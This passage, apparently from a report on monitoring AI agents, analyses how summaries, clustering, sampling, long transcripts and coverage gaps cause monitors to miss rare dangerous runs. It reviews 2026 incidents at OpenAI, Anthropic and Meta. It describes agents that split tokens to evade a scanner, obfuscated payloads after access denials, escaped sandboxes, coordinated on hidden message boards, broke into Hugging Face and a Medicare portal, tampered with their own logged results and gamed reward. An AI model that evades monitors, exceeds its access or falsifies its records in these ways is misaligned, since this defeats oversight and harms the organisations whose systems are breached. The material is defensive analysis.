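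Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful and 98% complete enough. These figures don't measure how likely a summary is to mention a rare dangerous step, because a summary could pass with minor omissions and the varied sample may have included few such steps. For the credential run, "the agent restarted the server and completed the release" would be an accurate summary, but it would omit the dangerous step.

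Sumers and colleagues say the second-stage reports were harder to check, though they found them highly reliable in practice. The checking process favoured that conclusion because reviewers opened the original interactions only if the report suggested a violation. They could therefore catch a report that exaggerated a harm, but were much less likely to catch one that omitted a harm. The team measured how well the harm categories matched the reviewers' judgements, but published no figures.

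Losses at the two stages compound. Suppose the first summary mentions a theft 90% of the time, and a report on 300 runs includes that detail 80% of the time. The theft then reaches the report 72% of the time. If the report flags the user for some other reason, a reviewer who opens ten of the 300 runs at random has only about a 3% chance of opening the one with the theft. The operator can reduce the loss by having the monitor score each run before summarising it. Anthropic uses summaries in addition to ordinary classifiers, which is sensible for the same reason.

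The grouping also determines which patterns a report can show. A report on one user can reveal a click farm run from a single account, but if 500 accounts each request one click, each report will describe one harmless click. Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, that looks for patterns across many users.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes another way to look across runs, developed at the security company Rival. Taxi converts the text of each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and sorts the steps into clusters. A language model names each cluster after reading only a small sample from it, so the system can cheaply cover millions of steps and find, for example, the same unnecessary action in thousands of unrelated runs.

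This method suits repeated problems better than isolated ones. In its simplest version, Taxi puts each new step into the nearest existing cluster, so a request made with a stolen token would probably join thousands of ordinary server requests. Dar acknowledges that long blocks of code can distort the clusters and that old clusters may stop fitting as agents change. Taxi keeps the full text of every step, so an engineer who suspects a particular token can still search for it.

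### What shortened records lose

*LogDx-CI* (2026) measures how well a language model can diagnose a failed software build from a shortened log. It tests the shortened logs in two ways. In one, the model has to answer from the shortened log alone. In the other, it has up to five turns and can use tools to look up missing information. Higher scores mean better diagnoses:

| How the log was shortened | Shortened log alone | With follow-up tools | Tool uses per case |
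|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by GPT-5 mini | 0.664 | 0.749 | 0.37 |
| Text search combined with a filter | 0.670 | 0.747 | 0.97 |
| Summary by Claude Haiku | 0.632 | 0.690 | 0.71 |
| Filtering tool called rtk-log | 0.249 | 0.689 | 2.60 |

The model could look up most of what a bad filter left out. A good summary was also much more useful to the model than the raw log. Follow-up tools raised the raw log's score by 0.335, and no method scored above 0.749 with tools, so the raw log alone can't have scored more than about 0.41.

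It would be risky to conclude from these tests that summaries are better for finding dangerous events, because the model only had to find the cause of a known build failure. The credential run ended in success, so a harmless-looking summary of it might give a model no reason to look anything up. With GPT-5 mini's summaries, the model settled on a diagnosis in its first turn about 60% of the time. That saved effort because the summaries put the cause of the failure first, but settling so early could be a problem in a monitor whose summaries sometimes omit the important step. A monitor can also only look things up if the operator has kept the original record.

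Some monitors use far less information than a summary contains. Datadog's *profiling coding agents via tool calls*, a summary of a conference talk, describes an analysis of 656 runs by three Claude models. The analysis used only the number, order and variety of tool calls. On well-defined tasks, every run it flagged involved misbehaviour, though this doesn't show how many bad runs it missed. The method failed on vague tasks, where a group of misaligned runs, which Datadog puts at 30%, looked normal until someone compared what the agents had produced. OpenTelemetry's default settings would keep roughly the information this method uses.

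The effect of deleting part of an agent's record depends on what the monitor needs to compare. Cao and colleagues check what an agent told the user against the data it had retrieved, its actions against company policy, and its claimed actions against its actual tool calls. If the operator deletes tool results to save space, nobody can tell whether the agent reported them accurately. Judging whether an action broke the agent's instructions also requires keeping the instructions that were in force at the time.

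A monitor can't make up for missing information by reading more of the same record. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) includes a test in which a single transcript contained nothing that could distinguish good runs from bad ones. Whether the transcript had 2 turns or 64, the monitors were right between 49.6% and 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. This illustrates the data processing inequality described earlier.

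### Long transcripts and transcripts in pieces

Keeping the full record creates a different problem, because language models become less reliable as their input gets longer. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, found this even in deliberately simple tasks, such as copying a series of repeated words. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, report that leading models missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when they appeared alone.

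Some monitors lose much more accuracy than others as transcripts get longer. In another test, *The Oversight Gap* gave seven monitors a pair of transcripts and a rule to apply, which was enough information to succeed. Their average accuracy declined smoothly as the transcripts grew from 2 turns to 64, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Two monitors that were almost perfect on short transcripts did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-transcript results predicted the drop. An operator who chose a monitor based on short transcripts could easily pick one of those two, and an average over several monitors would give little warning.

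One solution is to have the monitor read a long transcript in separate pieces, but this can split the evidence of a theft between them. Suppose the monitor reads the credential run in five pieces of ten steps. The server refuses the agent's own account in step 3, and the agent finds the administrator's token in step 44 and uses it in step 45. The last piece shows an agent reading a token from a project file and using it, which many legitimate programs do. The refusal that makes this suspicious is in the first piece.

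Dividing runs also gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 0.5% of harmless five-piece runs. In the imaginary fleet, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 a day to about 5,000. Overlapping the pieces would help only with steps that are close together, but the refusal and the theft here are more than 40 steps apart.

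The operator could instead give the monitor a running summary of the earlier pieces. That would work if the summary mentioned the refused request, but a summariser might leave it out as routine, since agents often meet refusals and errors. *SAFARI* proposes letting a model search the transcript and read selected parts while keeping notes in a short-term memory. A model using this method could find the token in step 45, search backwards for how the agent got it, and look for any earlier refusal. It would still have to recognise that the token was worth investigating, and *SAFARI* is designed for diagnosing agents already known to have failed.

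## Observations from monitoring systems in use at AI companies

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually had some independent way to tell which runs were bad. A company that monitors its own agents often has none, so when its monitor finds nothing serious, the company can't easily tell whether nothing serious happened or the monitor missed something.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

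OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can access some of the company's systems and inspect the code of its safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how the company was monitoring these agents in March 2026. The monitor, built with OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each conversation within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups.

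Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. Members of the safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed these alerts.

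That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read properly. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor gave a moderate label to one run in 20,000. Its false-alarm rate at that level was therefore at most about one in 20,000, far lower than the one in 1,000 assumed for the imaginary fleet. But a monitor this selective may miss more of the dangerous runs.

One of the cases shows why OpenAI had the monitor read whole conversations. An agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in separate steps so that no single step looked like a problem. It eventually switched to an approach that followed the rules, so someone who saw only the end of the run would have had no reason to object. OpenAI found that the wording of the agent's instructions had encouraged the behaviour. After OpenAI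 changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

### What "none at the highest level" shows

The rule of three limits what a sample might have missed, but OpenAI's monitor read almost everything. The main uncertainty here is its hit rate. If k runs deserved the highest severity level and the monitor gives each of them that level with probability h, the chance that it reports none is (1 − h)^k. For each hit rate, the table gives the largest number of such runs for which that chance is still at least 5%:

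| Hit rate | Severe runs compatible with no report |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

If the monitor catches at least half of the worst runs, OpenAI's result is very good evidence that there were at most a handful. If it catches one in a hundred, there could have been almost 300. The calculation also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If several agents schemed in the same way and the monitor couldn't detect it, the result would be compatible with any number of such agents.

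OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure with confidence how many bad runs the monitor missed in real use. As indirect evidence, it reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that might have gone unnoticed. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. Catching ten out of ten is compatible with a hit rate as low as 74%, while catching 30 out of 30 is compatible with a hit rate as low as about 90%. Employees also tend to report what they can see, such as a deleted file, so their reports are a poor test of whether the monitor can find behaviour that an agent hides.

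The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage changes to code. OpenAI considers that test easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

The alerts that staff set off on purpose could be more useful for measuring the hit rate. These come from planted test events, which are harmless imitations of dangerous events used to check whether the monitor reports them. Because staff know how many they planted, they can count the misses. If they planted 500 and the monitor flagged 400, its hit rate for events of that kind would be 80%. The hit rate for kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to imitate would still be unknown.

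### Agents that work for days

A monitor that checks a run only after it ends may be too late if the agent works unattended for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for such work. The company paused use of the model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

In one run, a scanner blocked the agent after detecting an authentication token. The agent split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the complete token. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that read this reasoning alongside the code could have identified the plan, but the scanner checked only for tokens.

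OpenAI then built a monitor that follows a run as it develops and can pause it so the user can inspect it. To test it, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity.

That judgement is open to question. In one of the missed cases, the agent issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the agent explored other machines for no good reason, and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. These cases did little or no harm, so "low" may fairly describe the outcome. But a company that grades severity only by outcome will group near misses with trivial faults, even if the agent would have done serious damage under slightly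 different circumstances.

The replays also included only cases where someone had already noticed the misconduct. They are a reasonable check that the company fixed known problems, but weaker evidence about how the monitor would handle new ones.

### Which traffic a coverage figure includes

The 99.9% coverage that OpenAI reported in March applied to internal coding agents. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. The coverage figure could therefore be correct without showing how well OpenAI was monitoring the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

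Evaluators from two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, estimated that up to July 2026 OpenAI's monitoring was meant to cover 75% to 94% of agent traffic from its strongest models and 99.2% of traffic from its internal Codex coding agents. They also estimated that it missed about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic from May to July (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*).

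If the Codex estimates apply to the same months, the monitor read about 89% of Codex traffic (0.992 × 0.90), although the company had set it up to read more than 99%. To find a gap like this, the operator would have to compare the number of runs the agents made with the number the monitor read, because a list of the systems connected to the monitor wouldn't show it.

Small gaps in coverage also matter more when dangerous events are rare. If the imaginary fleet's monitor read 94% of runs, and the other 6% were no different from the rest, there would be a 46% chance each week that at least one of the ten dangerous runs went unread. If it read 75%, the chance would be 94%.

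Unmonitored traffic probably differs from monitored traffic, since custom setups and research environments often lack the usual safeguards. For example, OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the July evaluations to measure what the models could do. If half of a company's dangerous runs occur in the 1% of traffic that its monitor doesn't cover, the monitor covers 99% of all runs but only 50% of the dangerous ones.

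### Coverage and paging rules since August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring after the incident. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its results) that involve tools. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it has since required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

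The system first uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

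This rule addresses events that a company records but doesn't act on. In many alerting systems, an agent keeps working while its alert waits in a queue. OpenAI's rule is to stop when in doubt, so each false alarm that staff can't quickly dismiss interrupts research. To avoid these interruptions, the company might make its highest-priority alerts very selective, which would make them catch a smaller share of dangerous events.

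The deadlines are still long compared with many runs. The alert can take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so a 20-minute run like the credential theft could end before anyone heard about it. An hour's delay matters much less for training and evaluation jobs that last days.

Dividing monitoring into stages saves computing power, but investigators can't examine activity that the first classifiers don't pass on. The classifiers therefore limit the hit rate of the whole system, however good the investigators are.

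OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. At that proportion, monitoring the imaginary fleet would take as much computing power as running another 200,000 agents' tasks a day. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so we can't work out coverage from the 20% figure.

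OpenAI also claims that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail. The claim would be more convincing if the system also caught incidents that its designers had never seen. The security team would also have had to act on the page to prevent the breach.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several ways of testing the system, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Audits could be especially valuable if they include runs that no monitor flagged. A random baseline sample, which keeps a share of runs regardless of their scores, gives every kind of miss some chance of being found. As explained earlier, though, small samples are much better at finding common misses than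 one-off events.

By November, OpenAI was reporting that it monitored all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If a research model reaches the internet, the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A separate control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If that control system becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models also stops. Automatic pauses avoid waiting for a person, but they require a condition that software can check reliably, such as whether a model has reached the internet. Software often can't reliably check whether a model is using a valid token that belongs to someone else.

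All these figures come from one company, so they don't show how much agent traffic Anthropic, Google DeepMind or other developers monitor. Published rates of misconduct, such as Anthropic's figure for subagents launched with permission checks disabled, don't show this either, because they cover only the completions that the developer monitored. A fair comparison between two developers would need the share of traffic that each one's monitor read, the kinds of work included, and how often each monitor caught similar planted test events.

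### Clio and the removal of small groups

A system can also hide individual cases on purpose. Anthropic published Clio in December 2024 as a way to learn how people use Claude without its staff reading their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio removes groups with too few conversations or accounts, and analysts browse the rest.

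The minimum size protects privacy because a description of a very small group is close to a description of one person. For example, "employees planning to report safety violations at a small chemical plant" contains no names, but if the group had two members, their employer might be able to identify them. A description of a group of thousands reveals much less about any individual.

The same minimum removes rare dangerous events. Suppose Clio processed the imaginary fleet's runs with a minimum of 100 accounts, and the ten dangerous runs came from ten accounts. If the summaries of those runs were unusual enough to form a separate group, Clio would delete the group. Otherwise, Clio would put the runs into a larger group, such as "restarting servers and completing software releases", whose description would reflect the thousands of ordinary runs. An analyst would see no sign of the thefts either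 way. A lower minimum would reveal more rare events but also expose more individuals.

Anthropic designed Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to search for, not to replace monitors that look at single conversations. For example, Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although the individual conversations looked harmless. Anthropic also used Clio to watch for unexpected misuse when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and to find kinds of conversation that its ordinary classifiers flagged too often or too rarely.

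Anthropic has since used Clio for purposes other than safety, such as its Economic Index, which began in 2025 and studies the kinds of work people do with Claude. The hierarchical summaries described earlier are a better tool for detecting a single account that misuses the model.

### Faults that affected a minority of requests

Aggregates can also be slow to reveal ordinary faults, even ones that affect far more than ten runs a week. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. According to a postmortem Anthropic published that September, one fault initially sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. A later change to how the company distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

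The early stage was hard to see because too few answers were affected to change the average much. For example, if a normal answer scores 80 out of 100 on a quality test and an affected one scores 40, the average falls from 80 to 79.68 when 0.8% of answers are affected, which is easy to mistake for noise. When 16% are affected, it falls to 73.6.

The fault looked much more widespread when counted by users affected than by requests affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Someone who makes hundreds of requests is quite likely to encounter a fault that affects 1% of requests.

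Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The rules are justified, but they made it harder to trace complaints to their causes.

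In this case, users noticed bad answers and complained. The user in the hijacking example would have had nothing to complain about, since the hotel prices were correct.

### Meta's upper limits for rare categories

Meta samples views on Facebook and Instagram and has reviewers label what was shown, to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. It calls this measure prevalence. Meta can give an estimate or a narrow range for common violations, but its samples have contained too few violations in some rare categories, such as terrorism, so it has published only an upper limit for those, for example 0.05% of views.

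A limit of 0.05% allows up to five violating views in every 10,000. On a service with 10 billion views a day, that would be between zero and 5 million violating views. The true number could rise from 50,000 to 500,000 a day and stay within the limit, so the published figure would not change. By the rule of three, a random sample of just 6,000 views with no violations would be enough to support a limit of 0.05%.

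Meta also uses automated detection and user reports to find and remove individual pieces of terrorist content, even though it has only a vague estimate of how much there is in total.

### AI agents that watch logs continuously

Some engineers now have AI agents watch their systems continuously instead of waiting for a fixed alert. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes an Anthropic engineering post about Claude instances that the team calls "superfans". Each monitors the health of one component, with access to its logs and measurements. Anthropic claims these agents detect subtle and novel problems that its traditional alerts don't.

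Congdon has built a prototype that monitors software just after someone changes it, when faults are more likely. An agent reads the service's code and writes a plan for what to monitor. Ordinary software carries out the plan, and if it finds something, an agent investigates and can bring in a person. Congdon reports that the prototype has found faults in systems that Congdon doesn't understand at all, with a speed and precision that would have been impossible a year earlier.

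Both accounts come from people describing their own tools, and neither gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. They are early signs that the approach is useful, but they don't show how many problems the agents missed. Congdon considers a large set of labelled examples essential for improving such a system, and the same examples could be used to measure how many problems it misses.

The approach could reduce one of the losses described earlier. Engineers look at dashboards because reading the logs would take too long, but an agent can go from an odd count to the underlying records in seconds and write a new query for each question. Congdon also argues that agents can investigate suspicious log lines that would never have been a high enough priority for a person to examine.

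Congdon's prototype produced cleaner signals and used far fewer tokens when the agent wrote the plan and ordinary software ran it than when the agent read continuously. But this design has some of the weakness of fixed rules, because the investigating agent looks only at what the plan picks out. A plan to check for errors and slow responses after a release would miss the credential run. The agent might write a better plan if it were told to look for misuse of credentials as well as faults, but Anthropic's and Congdon's examples both concern software health, where a problem usually makes something stop working.

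Operators could borrow the idea of watching more closely after a change. A new model, revised instructions or wider permissions can alter how agents behave, as OpenAI found when the wording of its instructions encouraged an agent to evade a restriction. The imaginary fleet's operator might have a monitor read every run for three days after each change and 10% of runs at other times. With one change a month, it would read about 19% of all runs. This would use the monitoring budget well if most misconduct followed changes, but a theft that depended on a token left in one project's files could happen on any day.

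## Agent incidents of 2026: what was recorded and when it was noticed

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Later accounts give the dates when the agents acted and when somebody noticed, so readers can see where the monitoring failed. The most detailed accounts are of the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The signals before the Hugging Face break-in

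The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in an environment that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest used Sol. During earlier training runs, agents had begun leaving messages for one another on an internal service for installing software.

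OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
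| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity caused an outage, and monitoring raised an alert | Staff opened a security incident, found that agents had administrator access, and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in without knowing who was responsible | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
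| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 |

One team saw the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. But the leaders in charge on July 5 didn't know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem after the outage. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. Nothing in this sequence suggests that an average, a label or a sample hid the danger.

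The June 27 decision looks strangest in hindsight, because responders had investigated the alert and correctly traced it to the agents. One plausible explanation is that people expect agents in a hacking test to set off security tools, so they can mistake a genuine warning for a sign that the test is working. In August OpenAI was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals. The company wrote in its technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a summary published the same day that they "should have".

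The alert that finally started the full response concerned agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Staff connected the two because they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had detected the attack first and ended it two days later.

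Even on July 19, agents worked faster than people could respond. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Responders removed the agents' administrator accounts early on July 20, about half a day after the alert.

### Missing coverage and a weak response

OpenAI did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these evaluations, so the transcripts of the ExploitGym runs went unmonitored. Staff also let the evaluation continue after a security tool had raised an alert. OpenAI therefore kept a record of the event but did not act on it, and investigators later read the transcripts.

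Press accounts have stressed one cause or the other. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the monitoring inadequate because it never alerted the researchers running the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused more on the signals that staff had seen. Both are right, but the staff's response seems the more serious problem, since wider monitoring would not have helped if people had responded to its alerts as they did on June 27.

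OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine the records, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, so the misconduct wasn't rare by the standards of the imaginary fleet.

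OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 50,000, about 2.4% of them used the message board, and a random baseline sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 91% chance of including at least one of those agents. Such a sample would probably have revealed the board if a monitor had read the sample, though a sample of that size would almost never catch one of the fleet's ten dangerous runs in 7 million. It might not have prevented the break-in, because some of the agents ran for days and a sample of finished runs could have come too late.

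A sample aimed at the hardest tasks would have worked better still. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Repeated failure was a very good guide to where agents would misbehave, because agents that couldn't solve a task looked for ways to cheat. In the credential example, however, an operator who kept only failed runs would have thrown away the dangerous transcript.

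OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. At least three warnings had already come by then: the sightings in May, the June alert two weeks before the break-in, and the July outage.

The page would have helped mostly because OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. They could not have shown that on June 27, because the alarm was real.

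### A flat rate with rising severity

OpenAI's later analysis contains an example of an aggregate that could hide danger. Investigators ran monitors over the stored reasoning from one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, and measured how often agents communicated without authorization. In OpenAI's published charts, the overall rate stays roughly flat during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they had no permission to share, rises sharply.

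OpenAI drew the second chart on an expanded vertical scale, presumably because serious cases were still a small part of the total. As with the policy violations described earlier, serious cases could have increased without visibly raising the total, either by replacing trivial ones or because only a few were added to a steady number of trivial ones.

OpenAI measured the flat rate only after the incident, so it didn't mislead anyone at the time. The charts are therefore evidence only of what a dashboard could have hidden.

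OpenAI could draw them because it had kept the transcripts. Investigators knew which messages to count as serious only after they had seen where such communication could lead, and they then applied that definition to runs from months earlier. If the company had kept only a daily count of unauthorized messages, nobody could have separated out the serious ones afterwards. A separate counter for serious messages would also have shown the rise, but only if somebody had defined that category before training began.

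A second measurement by OpenAI gave a different result. The rate at which agents probed parts of their environment outside their task rose during a training run. A simple trend line would have provided a warning there, without separating mild cases from severe ones. Both results come from training runs that OpenAI chose and monitors that it had improved with hindsight. Wijk and colleagues did not check them because the models' behavior in training was outside the scope of their investigation.

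Training also aggregates information, because it reduces a whole run to a reward. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a positive reward. Like a status field that reads "success", a reward omits how the agent succeeded, but it also changes the model. OpenAI says that rewards like this one reinforced the behavior. An investigator could later find what had happened in the transcript, but by then the model had already learned from the reward.

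### Whether the agents' own records were reliable

These findings depend on the transcripts being accurate, and some agents in the incident tried to alter the records of their own actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined (about 7%). All of these alterations were small and obvious tests. They found no sign of larger or subtler tampering, but could not rule it out.

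The two accounts may concern different things. A log can accurately store what the system returned and still be wrong about what happened, if the system returned something false. The 7% is the more useful figure for someone designing a monitor, because a false result would mislead the monitor even if the log was intact. The disagreement remains unsettled. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

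Both investigations concluded that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer, and found little or no sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. The agents' written reasoning was especially valuable evidence because they discussed their plans openly in it. Future agents may be less open, particularly if they expect a monitor to read their reasoning.

An altered step should be grouped with the events that were never recorded, because the log lacks the detail that made the step dangerous. Storing the transcript longer would not recover that detail. An operator would need a second record from a system the agent couldn't change.

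Wijk and colleagues used two records in this way to estimate how much was missing. They took 100 random messages from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because resets of the agents' environments had erased recent activity. The comparison can't reveal anything missing from both records, but it takes little work. The imaginary fleet's operator could likewise check a sample of requests in a server's log against the agents' transcripts.

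The investigation also showed how much its findings depended on the way OpenAI selected transcripts. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285, found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. These covered at most a quarter of the agents on the board. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board, and the researchers substantially revised their report.

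Most of these transcripts were too long for a person to read, often many millions of tokens. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze them. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Sol's analyses often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. One summary described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had another AI agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh.

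This error is the incident's closest example of a severe event being lost in a summary, and it happened during the investigation. It did no lasting damage because the researchers still had the original transcript. An operator who keeps only summaries could not correct a similar error.

### Incidents found by searching old transcripts

On June 19, Australian time (still June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a government website for Medicare statistics. The entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, says the site had reportedly blocked the agent repeatedly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released to Australia's parliament to reconstruct what followed. The public learned of the incident 97 days after it happened:

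| Period, Australian dates | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI's security team |
| September 10 to September 24 | 14 | OpenAI and, from September 11, the agency that runs Medicare |

OpenAI had recorded the case internally by August 12, after a review of "billions" of old evaluation and training runs. A 30-day retention period would have deleted the transcript more than three weeks earlier, so the event would have been reduced away instead of kept. The review must also have been very selective, since wrongly flagging even one run in a million would have produced 2,000 false alarms if it covered 2 billion runs.

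The remaining 43 days came from slow responses, not all of them OpenAI's. The company took 29 days to email the agency, Services Australia. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it waited, as a monitor's alert can, for almost 36 hours until staff saw it in a routine check. They confirmed the security flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

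The two sides still dispute parts of the case. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's position that the agent hacked the portal and accessed public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said that it had written files to an internal server. Novaknown, in *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), objected that OpenAI's published account did not support this, and that the system was largely a public source of statistics. But OpenAI wrote in its email to Services Australia, which ABC News later obtained, that the model had created a small test file on the server. So at least part of Albanese's claim seems correct.

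Both sides say they have no evidence that the agent reached personal records, though Albanese added "at this stage", as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported. The agency's logs could help establish what the agent did, but only if they are detailed enough and go back to June.

Anthropic found its incidents in much the same way. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 past evaluation runs, according to The Next Web. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which a model had reached the internet from a partner's test environment and compromised the systems of three organizations, according to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore. Anthropic too had kept records of these events without acting on them, and it found them within nine days of having a reason to look.

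Sampling would have been a poor substitute for that search because these incidents, unlike the message board, were rare enough for a sample to miss. If each was confined to one run, a random 10% of the 141,006 runs would have had a 27% chance of including at least one of the three and a one in 1,000 chance of including all three.

Automated security alerts on June 27 and July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and the second started the investigation that identified OpenAI's role at Hugging Face. However, none of the alerts OpenAI describes was about the break-in itself, and the Australian and Anthropic cases were discovered only when the companies went back through old runs. The Next Web goes too far in arguing that automated detection found none of the two companies' breakouts and that manual audits and outside researchers found them all.

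The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also published a report on unsanctioned behavior by agents during cybersecurity testing. Wijk and colleagues cite it when they note that other companies' agents have used improvised message boards too.

### Incidents that nobody has reported

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic cases mainly involved an event that went unrecorded or that aggregation had removed. This does not show that such losses are uncommon, because the cases became known through surviving records.

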